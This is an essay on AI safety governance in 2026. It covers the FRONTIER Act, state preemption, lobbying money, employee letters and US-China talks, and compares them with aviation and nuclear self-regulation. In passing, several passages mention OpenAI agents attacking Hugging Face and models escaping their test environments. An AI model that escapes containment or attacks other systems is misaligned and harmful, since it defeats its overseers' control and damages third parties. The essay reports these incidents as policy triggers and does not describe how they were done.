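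The bill covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take almost four months to do that many. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes three tiers, and a company in a higher tier also has the duties of the lower tiers.

| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending, measured over three years | Added duties |
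|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model, and tell the government about critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and have an independent audit every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

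The annual audit checks whether a company has followed the rules and its own framework. The verifier has the harder task of judging whether the company has reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. A catastrophe here means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from causes such as a weapon the model helped to build or a model escaping control.

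A new official in the Department of Commerce would license the verifiers, who could see a company's unredacted records at any time. But the developers would still hire the verifiers, which the Gujarat experiment suggests is a weak point. The bill's sponsors seem to have worried about this too, since the bill would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry.

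The bill would not require a licence for any model. A verifier that thinks a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after finding again that the model poses such a risk.

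The FRONTIER Act's emergency power differs from licensing mainly in who bears the burden of proof. An applicant for a licence must convince the authority that its model is safe enough. Under the Act, a developer may proceed until the government finds an imminent danger, and the Secretary would have to justify the emergency order at a hearing. When the evidence is unclear, which may be most of the time, a licensing authority can refuse a licence, but the Secretary can't block the model. However, unlike a licence required only for releases, the emergency power would cover models that a company uses only internally, like the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

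Developers could be fined up to $1 million a day for each ordinary violation and up to $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order. A year of fines at the lower maximum would total $365 million, about 7% of a $5 billion annual revenue. That would be harder for developers to dismiss than a single $1 million fine in California.

ARI thought the bill better than the June draft but objected that it gave whistleblowers no way to report violations and overrode state safeguards. Trahan has since changed her position on the states, and a new summary she published on 19 November would keep state laws that are stricter than the federal one. Her revision would also add audits and disclosures for AI systems that help build new ones with little human involvement. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026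 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the original bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again.

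The next Congress will be more favourable. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even with every Democrat in favour, a bill that Trump vetoed would need the votes of up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, is working with two Democrats on the SAFE AI Act, whose outline includes safety frameworks, incident reports and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on which ideas could become law.

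### Do conflicting state laws create demand for a national one?

American aviation firms wanted a federal law partly because the states had begun to write their own. AI companies make the same argument. The trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, 131 of which became law (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, says the industry wants one harmonised standard.

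Those totals exaggerate the problem for frontier developers, because very few of the laws concern catastrophic risk. The ones that do are similar. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A company that reports life-threatening incidents within 24 hours and all others within 72 meets both states' deadlines. The contradiction Schruers described in a December debate concerned online child safety, where states may require proof of a user's age while restricting the data needed to prove it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports his concern that states will define AI products differently, which could become a real problem as more of them pass laws.

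Even when state laws don't conflict, the strictest large state effectively sets the rule for the whole country, because developers can't sensibly train a separate model for each state.

Companies that ask for a single national rule may want uniform requirements or weaker ones. Suppose complying with separate state laws costs a developer $10 million a year, including $3 million because the laws differ. An equally strict national law would cost $7 million, saving the developer $3 million through uniformity. A lax one might cost $2 million, saving another $5 million through leniency. The developer could call either law a national standard.

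Early attempts at pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, offered no national safety rules in return. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the government. Republicans in Congress then proposed a ten-year ban on such laws. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1 in July. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered onerous.

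Pressure on individual states has sometimes weakened or stopped AI legislation. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia's bill on frontier models passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

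Federal proposals to pre-empt state AI laws included serious duties for developers only in 2026, after California, New York and Illinois had passed their own laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan, which would have required audits every six months and imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. The July bill replaced the freeze with a ban on new state duties covering transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at those three states' laws. The June draft appeared a month before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't explain why the two parties began to negotiate.

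This is fairly good evidence that state laws created demand for a national one, though less directly than the industry's argument suggests. Companies wanted Congress to remove the state laws, so Democrats could ask for federal safety duties in exchange. In June, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it in court to attack state laws. Fiefia also objected to the freeze's length at the December debate, calling three years "a lifetime in AI."

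The companies' response to Trahan's new version will indicate whether they want uniform rules or weaker ones, because it would impose federal duties on them without much protection from state laws. A developer that wanted weaker rules would have nothing to gain from it, but one that cared only about uniformity could still accept it if Congress matched the strictest state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center recommends, because states would then have less reason to add their own rules.

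### Political spending on both sides

Leading the Future, a political fund that wants light national rules instead of state laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. It chose Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. The New York Times reported that Meta had put about $65 million into its own funds for state elections by February 2026.

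In the same month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards and opposes pre-emption without strong federal rules. On these early figures, opponents of strict state laws had more than nine times that amount, though the comparison isn't quite fair because Leading the Future had many donors and Public First Action had donors besides Anthropic.

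The donations are better evidence of what companies want than their speeches, because donations cost money. They are consistent with Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 and Meta's refusal to sign the EU code. OpenAI's position is less clear, because the donation came from Brockman rather than the company, and a national framework could be strict or lax.

It is unclear how much effect the money had. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills, which a safety licence would not reduce.

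### Which conditions held

The burden each rule would impose best explains the developers' positions. More of them found SB 53 acceptable than SB 1047, after California had removed the ban, the audits and the largest fines. xAI likewise accepted the part of the EU code that it thought it could manage. The California comparison is stronger evidence than a company's agreement to a single rule, because the two bills cover much the same subject and their burdens can be compared directly.

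The laws cover few developers because legislators set high thresholds for computing power and revenue. They also carry penalties and exclusive benefits, which the voluntary pledges lacked. Developers can be fined for breaking the laws, and only signatories can use the EU code to show that they obey the AI Act.

A regulator can easily see whether a company has published a safety plan, but will find it harder to learn whether the plan works. Illinois's audits should help with this from 2028.

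The loss that AI developers share when public trust falls grew in 2026 as they disclosed one incident after another, and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act cited models that had escaped their test environments. But this shared loss doesn't predict which companies support binding rules. Meta would suffer at least as much as Anthropic from a collapse in public trust, yet it has mostly opposed such rules.

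The threat of law worked partly as it had in aviation: companies turned to Congress because they disliked what the states were doing. It has also made them more selective about which laws they support. While a federal law seemed unlikely, a developer could safely praise the idea of one and oppose each bill. That will be harder in 2027, when the Democratic majorities can bring a bill to a vote and each company will have to say whether it supports it.

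## Politics that the accounts leave out

The table compares the seven cases. INPO is the nuclear utilities' private inspectorate, and SAFA is the standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning.

| | Aviation licensing, 1926 | Nuclear utilities (INPO) | Chemicals (Responsible Care) | DNA screening | AI pledges | AI joint testing and SAFA | AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
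| **Strength** | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak so far | Stronger than the pledges |
| **Shared loss** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Feared but not suffered | Yes, and growing | Yes | Yes |
| **Few parties** | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Checkable conduct** | Yes | Partly | Partly | Hardly | Hardly | Partly | Partly |
| **Exclusive benefits or penalties** | Yes | Yes | Hardly any | Weak until 2024 | Hardly any | None yet | Yes |
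| **Bearable cost** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes in 2009, less so now | Yes | Partly | Varies by law |
| **Threat of law** | Firms wanted a federal law | Yes | Yes | Weak | Varied | Weak, then growing | Yes, from the states |
| **Trigger** | Airmail contracts and the Mitchell dispute | Three Mile Island | Bhopal | A dispute over cheaper screening | Government invitations | Hassabis's essay, perhaps the Hugging Face attack | State bills in the US, the AI Act in Europe |
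| **Who proposed it** | Industry and Hoover | Utilities | Trade associations | Suppliers | Governments | Developers | Lawmakers |
| **Who stayed out** | Barnstormers working in one state | Nobody | Most companies, mainly smaller ones | Dozens of smaller suppliers | Most Chinese developers, and some American ones each time | Meta and others | Nobody the laws cover, though Meta refused the EU code |
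| **Did members comply?** | Mail carriers had strong reason to | Mostly, but slowly at Peach Bottom | Hard to tell, as they set their own targets | Largely unknown | Partly | The 2025 tests took place, but SAFA has not launched | Mostly too early to tell |
| **Did safety improve?** | Unclear | Yes, though INPO's share is unclear | Probably fewer accidents, but no less pollution | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Too early to tell |

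Strong regimes differ most clearly from weak ones in having exclusive benefits and penalties. This is partly true by definition, since most people would call a regime with penalties strong. But the airmail contracts came before aircraft licensing, and nuclear operators shared liability for accidents before they founded INPO. In both industries, something outside the agreement already made carelessness expensive. A public agency could also ground the aircraft or close the plant.

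Shared loss and bearable cost appear in both strong and weak regimes, so they can't explain the difference. Nuclear utilities and chemical companies both faced the threat of new laws, with very different results. Regimes with fewer members even seem to be weaker, since the AI pledges had few parties while the 1926 law covered hundreds of flyers. That doesn't refute Olson, because a government can organise a group too large to organise itself.

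Only two of the regimes are clearly strong, so other features they share could also explain the pattern. For example, both were American, and both regulated machines that an inspector could visit. Political factors outside the six conditions may also have mattered.

### Who sets the terms

Fearon treats a dispute over terms as a contest of patience, but the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in 1991 that power often settles such disputes. He studied international communications, where governments could gain from several agreements but disagreed about which to choose. Such agreements lie on the Pareto frontier if no party can do better without another doing worse.

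Two countries that broadcast on the same frequency interfere with each other's signals, so neither can solve the problem alone. Governments therefore agreed on how to share the radio spectrum, although the rules changed as the balance of power shifted. But a country with satellites can photograph its neighbours without their consent, and Krasner found that governments had formed no regime for this.

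The DNA suppliers' dispute over who would control the screening rules fits his argument well. The five companies with most of the capacity didn't have to outwait the smaller ones, because they could announce their own protocol and start using it.

AI development is more like satellite photography than radio, since no developer can block another's release. Leading developers can write standards without asking the rest, as SAFA's founders have begun to do. But Meta's opposition helped keep the founders from getting government backing, so a company left out of the drafting may still have power elsewhere.

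Lloyd Gruber, in *Ruling the World* (2000), explains why a party might join an agreement that leaves it worse off than before. If the others can profitably go ahead without it, the party can no longer keep the old situation and has to choose between joining and being left out. Gruber calls this "go-it-alone power" and uses it to explain the North American Free Trade Agreement and European monetary union.

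Suppose three AI developers each earn 100. Two of them create a safety certificate, and large customers start to prefer certified models. The two founders now earn 105 each, while the third company earns 85. If it joins, it earns 92 and the founders earn 102 each. It will join, even though it will be 8 worse off than before the certificate existed. A functional account would be wrong if it treated the company's signature as evidence that the certificate had made it better off.

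The US government has had this kind of power over DNA suppliers. Eurofins, a European company, declared that it met US purchasing rules because it wanted to keep selling to federally funded laboratories. SAFA's founders don't have that power yet. If their standards slowed them down, Meta could stay outside and take their customers, so the founders might not be better off going ahead alone.

Gruber's argument is hard to test on INPO. Utilities that disliked inspections had little choice about joining once their insurer expected it, but Three Mile Island had already ended the status quo they might have preferred. Rosecrance's *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?* praises Gruber's insights into why states join institutions but disagrees with his explanation of why institutions have grown stronger and more numerous.

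### Governments as sponsors

Aviation firms needed licensing throughout the early 1920s, but Congress acted only after Coolidge took up the cause. AI developers have had more trouble finding a sponsor. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set AI rules, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). They did so a month before the Hugging Face attack, so it can't explain their interest in common rules. Kinnard's *'We can't stifle it'* (2026) reports that by September President Trump was saying that AI leaders "have to self-police". The companies' need for common rules had probably grown by then, but the plan for a public body still failed.

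Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to form a coalition of countries willing to regulate AI, according to The National. King Charles has presented a set of AI principles at a Buckingham Palace reception attended by executives from six large technology companies. Under the principles, developers and business users share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but their backers don't intend the principles to shape future regulation. Britain can bring executives together more easily than it can force them to make concessions. The EU has more influence because it can order a company to withdraw a model from a large market.

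It also matters whom a government listens to. Mattli and Woods, in *The Politics of Global Regulation* (2009), examine how small groups of powerful firms take control of regulation and how others can prevent it. As Bazin (2010), in a review of *The Politics of Global Regulation*, explains, their framework has two parts:

- **Supply.** The bodies that write and enforce rules may be open to the public or run like private clubs.
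- **Demand.** People outside the industry need information about the problem, interests in common and persuasive ideas about what to do.

Firms are likely to get the rules they want unless the forum is open and demand for rules is broad. An open forum is not enough if other groups don't take part. In *The Interest Ecology of Finance*, Pagliari and Young found that few groups outside business took part in public consultations on financial rules.

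Officials developed the federal testing framework of August 2026 in a fairly closed process, discussing drafts with staff from Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Asianet Newsable's *Jamie Dimon Reportedly Wants Banks, Tech Giants, Utilities, And Other Sectors to Team Up* cites a report that the framework would exempt American open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from voluntary government testing. Nvidia and Meta both publish such models. The exemption looks like a result of their influence, but the government may also have given up little by granting it, because its testers can examine published weights without permission.

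State legislatures are more open, and their laws were tougher than the federal framework. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), from the sponsors of several of these laws, described the recent hacking incidents as a "warning shot". But openness did not protect the strictest proposals, since California and New York both dropped their bans on dangerous releases.

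INPO is harder for Mattli and Woods to explain. It worked like a private club and kept its reports from the public, but the plants' performance still improved. A closed body can apparently serve the public if its members stand to lose enough from accidents and a public regulator also watches them.

### Do safety rules protect large firms?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for instance to keep competitors out, which is known as regulatory capture. Olson's free-rider problem explains why the public doesn't stop them. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers $2 a year and earns each of ten companies $20 million. Hardly any customer will spend a day fighting over $2, but every company can afford a lobbyist. Ziegler (2016), in *After Dodd-Frank*, notes that the idea of capture dominated political science research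 on regulation for decades.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* applies the argument to Amodei's call for slower development. Developers lose money because they must keep training expensive models to avoid being overtaken. An agreement to slow down would let the leading companies cut this spending together, while compliance costs kept smaller companies out. The article also argues that cooperation with China could reduce competition from cheap Chinese models.

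In the two-firm example, an agreement was worth making only if it prevented enough accidents, but companies that also saved on training might sign one with no safety benefit at all. This applies much more to agreements on pace than to shared tests, which add to a company's costs.

Whether pacing would strangle small companies depends on how lawmakers write the rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, the annual audit applies only to developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion. If the audit cost $20 million, it would be at most 2% of a covered developer's AI spending, and a start-up below the thresholds would pay nothing. The article compares pacing to a Depression-era plan for industrial cartels that covered only firms with at least 50 employees. But a threshold like that exempts small firms, so the comparison does not support the claim that pacing would strangle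 them.

Exempting small companies from safety rules doesn't remove every advantage the rules can give closed developers. Open-weight developers of any size would be unable to meet a requirement that they be able to recall a dangerous model. Anthropic, which doesn't publish the weights of its main models, did not sign a recent letter supporting open-weight models. Willison quotes its reply that it "has never advocated for a ban" on them, but this doesn't address the suspicion that a strict enough safety rule could have the same effect.

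Carpenter and Moss think capture has plausibly contributed to major crises, but point out that regulation has also solved serious problems, such as unsafe food. Firms can capture regulation by weakening it as well as by using it against competitors, and in AI there is more evidence of weakening. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, and the law that followed a year later left out the bill's ban and set much smaller fines. This shows influence, but it shows capture only if the missing duties would have served the public, which the two sides dispute.

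In aviation, aircraft licensing did little to exclude competitors because old planes could qualify, but the Post Office later gave most of its new routes to three companies. An industry can capture one part of a government's programme without capturing the safety rules.

### Specialists and their ideas

Theories of capture assume that companies know what they want. Schneiberg and Bartley (2008) review how research on American regulation moved beyond this assumption to include experts, professionals and ideas. In one of the best-known contributions, the political scientist Peter Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised specialists who share beliefs about what causes a problem, what counts as evidence and what to do about it. Governments that are unsure of their interests turn to these specialists for advice. In the Mediterranean, for example, marine scientists helped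 persuade rival governments to control pollution, partly by taking government jobs.

AI specialists agree on more than the companies have promised. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts, in which 98% agreed that AI developers should test their models for dangerous abilities and 93% agreed that developers should pause if they found any that were sufficiently dangerous. Testing has since become common among the leading developers, but they have not agreed on what "sufficiently dangerous" means. Haas's theory would predict this, because the specialists haven't agreed on a definition either.

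Experts also disagree about the size of the risk. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes them as divided between a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilisation and a chance above 90%. His description leaves out the many researchers who put the chance below 2%. A company could find a qualified adviser to support almost any view of the expected loss.

In DNA synthesis, specialists helped preserve expert review when the two largest suppliers wanted to automate it. But competitors that had already paid for their own experts also objected, so it is hard to separate the influence of the specialists' ideas from that of the competitors' commercial interests. This problem is worse in AI, where many of the leading specialists work for the companies that any agreement would regulate.

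### The employees' letter

Employees of rival AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They explained that each company is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day. Only 13 current and former employees had signed a 2024 letter on the right to warn the public about AI risks, and The Hill reports that six of them were anonymous. Anonymity was still common in 2026. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the new list on the first day, and 267 of its 1,134 signatories were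 anonymous.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, from the newsletter thezvi, reproduces an estimate that about 10% of Anthropic employees had signed the letter, compared with roughly 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. The estimate uses employee numbers from LinkedIn, which may be quite inaccurate. Senior researchers signed at higher rates than these shares suggest.

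A letter like this could affect companies in two ways. Employees with rare skills are hard to ignore because they can threaten to leave. They can also show companies that people at a rival want the same thing. Google and OpenAI employees had used this second approach in an earlier letter about military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on Military AI* quotes their complaint that the government was trying to divide the companies: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand."

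In the repeated version of the two-firm example, a company with a discount factor of 0.9 should cooperate only if it thinks the chance that its rival will cooperate too is more than two-thirds. A letter that raised the company's estimate from 60% to 70% would change its decision.

There is little sign that employees forced the companies to act. Amodei signed the letter himself, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatures were also poor predictors of what each company would do. Meta's chief scientist signed, but Meta later opposed a common authority. thezvi noted that signatures from xAI were conspicuously missing, yet its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September.

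Employees may matter more as sources of information. At Peach Bottom, outside engineers, not INPO's inspectors, told the regulator that operators were asleep. AI companies can discourage such reports through confidentiality agreements or dismissals, so legal protection for whistleblowers may help enforcement more than another letter would.

Public pressure can work without an agreement. Lenox thought it was one of the main reasons chemical companies cut their emissions in the 1990s, whether or not they had joined Responsible Care.

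### The companies that use AI

FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council on 19 November 2026. *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that the seven companies believe technology companies have made most AI policy, while the businesses using AI have to manage many of its risks.

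John Bailey, an adviser to the council, said that AI developers have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that rely on their models, so an airline might not learn that a model it uses had caused an incident elsewhere. He also said that a sudden order to shut down a model could be dangerous if companies had built the model into critical systems.

Because of the second worry, business users might oppose an emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act, which lets the government suspend a model already in use. But they could support strict testing before release, because a fault found then would not interrupt anyone's business. Licensing could therefore suit a bank that uses a model better than it suits the model's developer.

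Other business users had organised earlier. In June 2025, eight technology companies, including Salesforce and Docusign, formed an AI Integrators Council (Axios, 2025). Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan has been expanding another group to share information about AI threats and work on safeguards with the government. CNA's *JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks* reports that he contacted more than 40 companies, from banks to railways.

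Large customers could refuse to buy untested models, which would supply the exclusive benefit that SAFA lacks. The older cases suggest that customers matter when they attach conditions to their spending. Airmail carriers had to keep their aircraft licensed because the Post Office was their main source of income. Drug companies, by contrast, were unlikely to rely on the seal that careful DNA suppliers had planned, and it never became important. The Deployer Council has so far asked for information and influence, but it doesn't appear to have asked its members to buy only from developers that accept shared tests.

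### Would restraint help China?

American developers and officials fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, particularly because Chinese open-weight models are catching up. A similar worry applies to any country's rules. In the 2000s, US officials decided against compulsory DNA screening partly because they thought it would put American suppliers at a disadvantage abroad.

The strength of the argument depends on what the developers agree to. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, and a shared test delays each release by four weeks. If they keep training the next model during the test, their lead in released models falls to about five months and stays there. If they instead agree to develop at half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed, the Chinese companies would catch up in a year.

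Some safety rules would protect the American lead in AI. For example, requiring companies to secure their model weights would make the weights harder for foreign governments to steal. Rules on sales can also bind foreign companies, as the EU's AI Act does, but no government can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Amodei proposes combining a slowdown with tighter controls on chip exports to China. A larger lead would give American companies more time for safety work. But export controls also give the Chinese government less reason to trust American proposals for restraint, and they hurt Anthropic's competitors.

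Rival governments have cooperated on dangerous technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for both countries and the designs revealed little about American weapons (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025).

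Sharing AI safety research can be risky because it may make models more capable, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or let a rival plant a hidden flaw. A joint test for knowledge of biological weapons, for instance, might reveal what each country knows about them. Bucknall and colleagues think research into shared protocols and ways of verifying compliance is more suitable for sharing.

In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could help prevent an accident from becoming a crisis. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might easily have mistaken the break-in for an American attack.

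Talks alone can't show whether a company in either country tested its latest model, so they don't remove the fear of being the only one to slow down. The two governments agreed in November 2024 to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, but that promise placed no burden on their AI companies. The dialogue would do more to weaken the China argument if it produced a method for checking compliance. Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks the United States and China would be enough to start such an arrangement, which would at least keep the number of parties small.

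### Can the payoffs include politics?

A defender of the functional account could reply that none of this requires a new theory. Power, public pressure and expert advice all change what companies expect to gain or lose, so they can be included in the payoffs.

In the two-firm example, a company gains c + g − pL by skipping a test, which is 10 + 8 − 6 = 12. Suppose specialists persuade it that its expected loss is 9 instead of 6. Large customers start asking for test results, which cuts the business it could win by skipping from 8 to 3. If it skipped the test, resignations would also cost it 5. Its gain is now

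10 + 3 − 9 − 5 = −1

and it will run the test. Specialists alone would have left it a gain of 9, and customers or employees alone a gain of 7. Putting the factors in the same units shows that several weak pressures could achieve together what none of them could achieve separately.

Like the condition of bearable cost, the reply works only if someone can estimate the values before the companies decide. A researcher could measure some of them by then, for example by counting how many contracts with large customers require a tested model, or how many employees have quit over safety.

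Other factors are harder to treat as payoffs because they determine what game the companies are playing. The calculation assumes two companies are choosing whether to run an existing test. It doesn't show who chose the test, why a third company had no say, or whether having no common test is still an option. It also treats each company as having a single set of interests, although Meta's chief scientist and chief executive evidently wanted different things.
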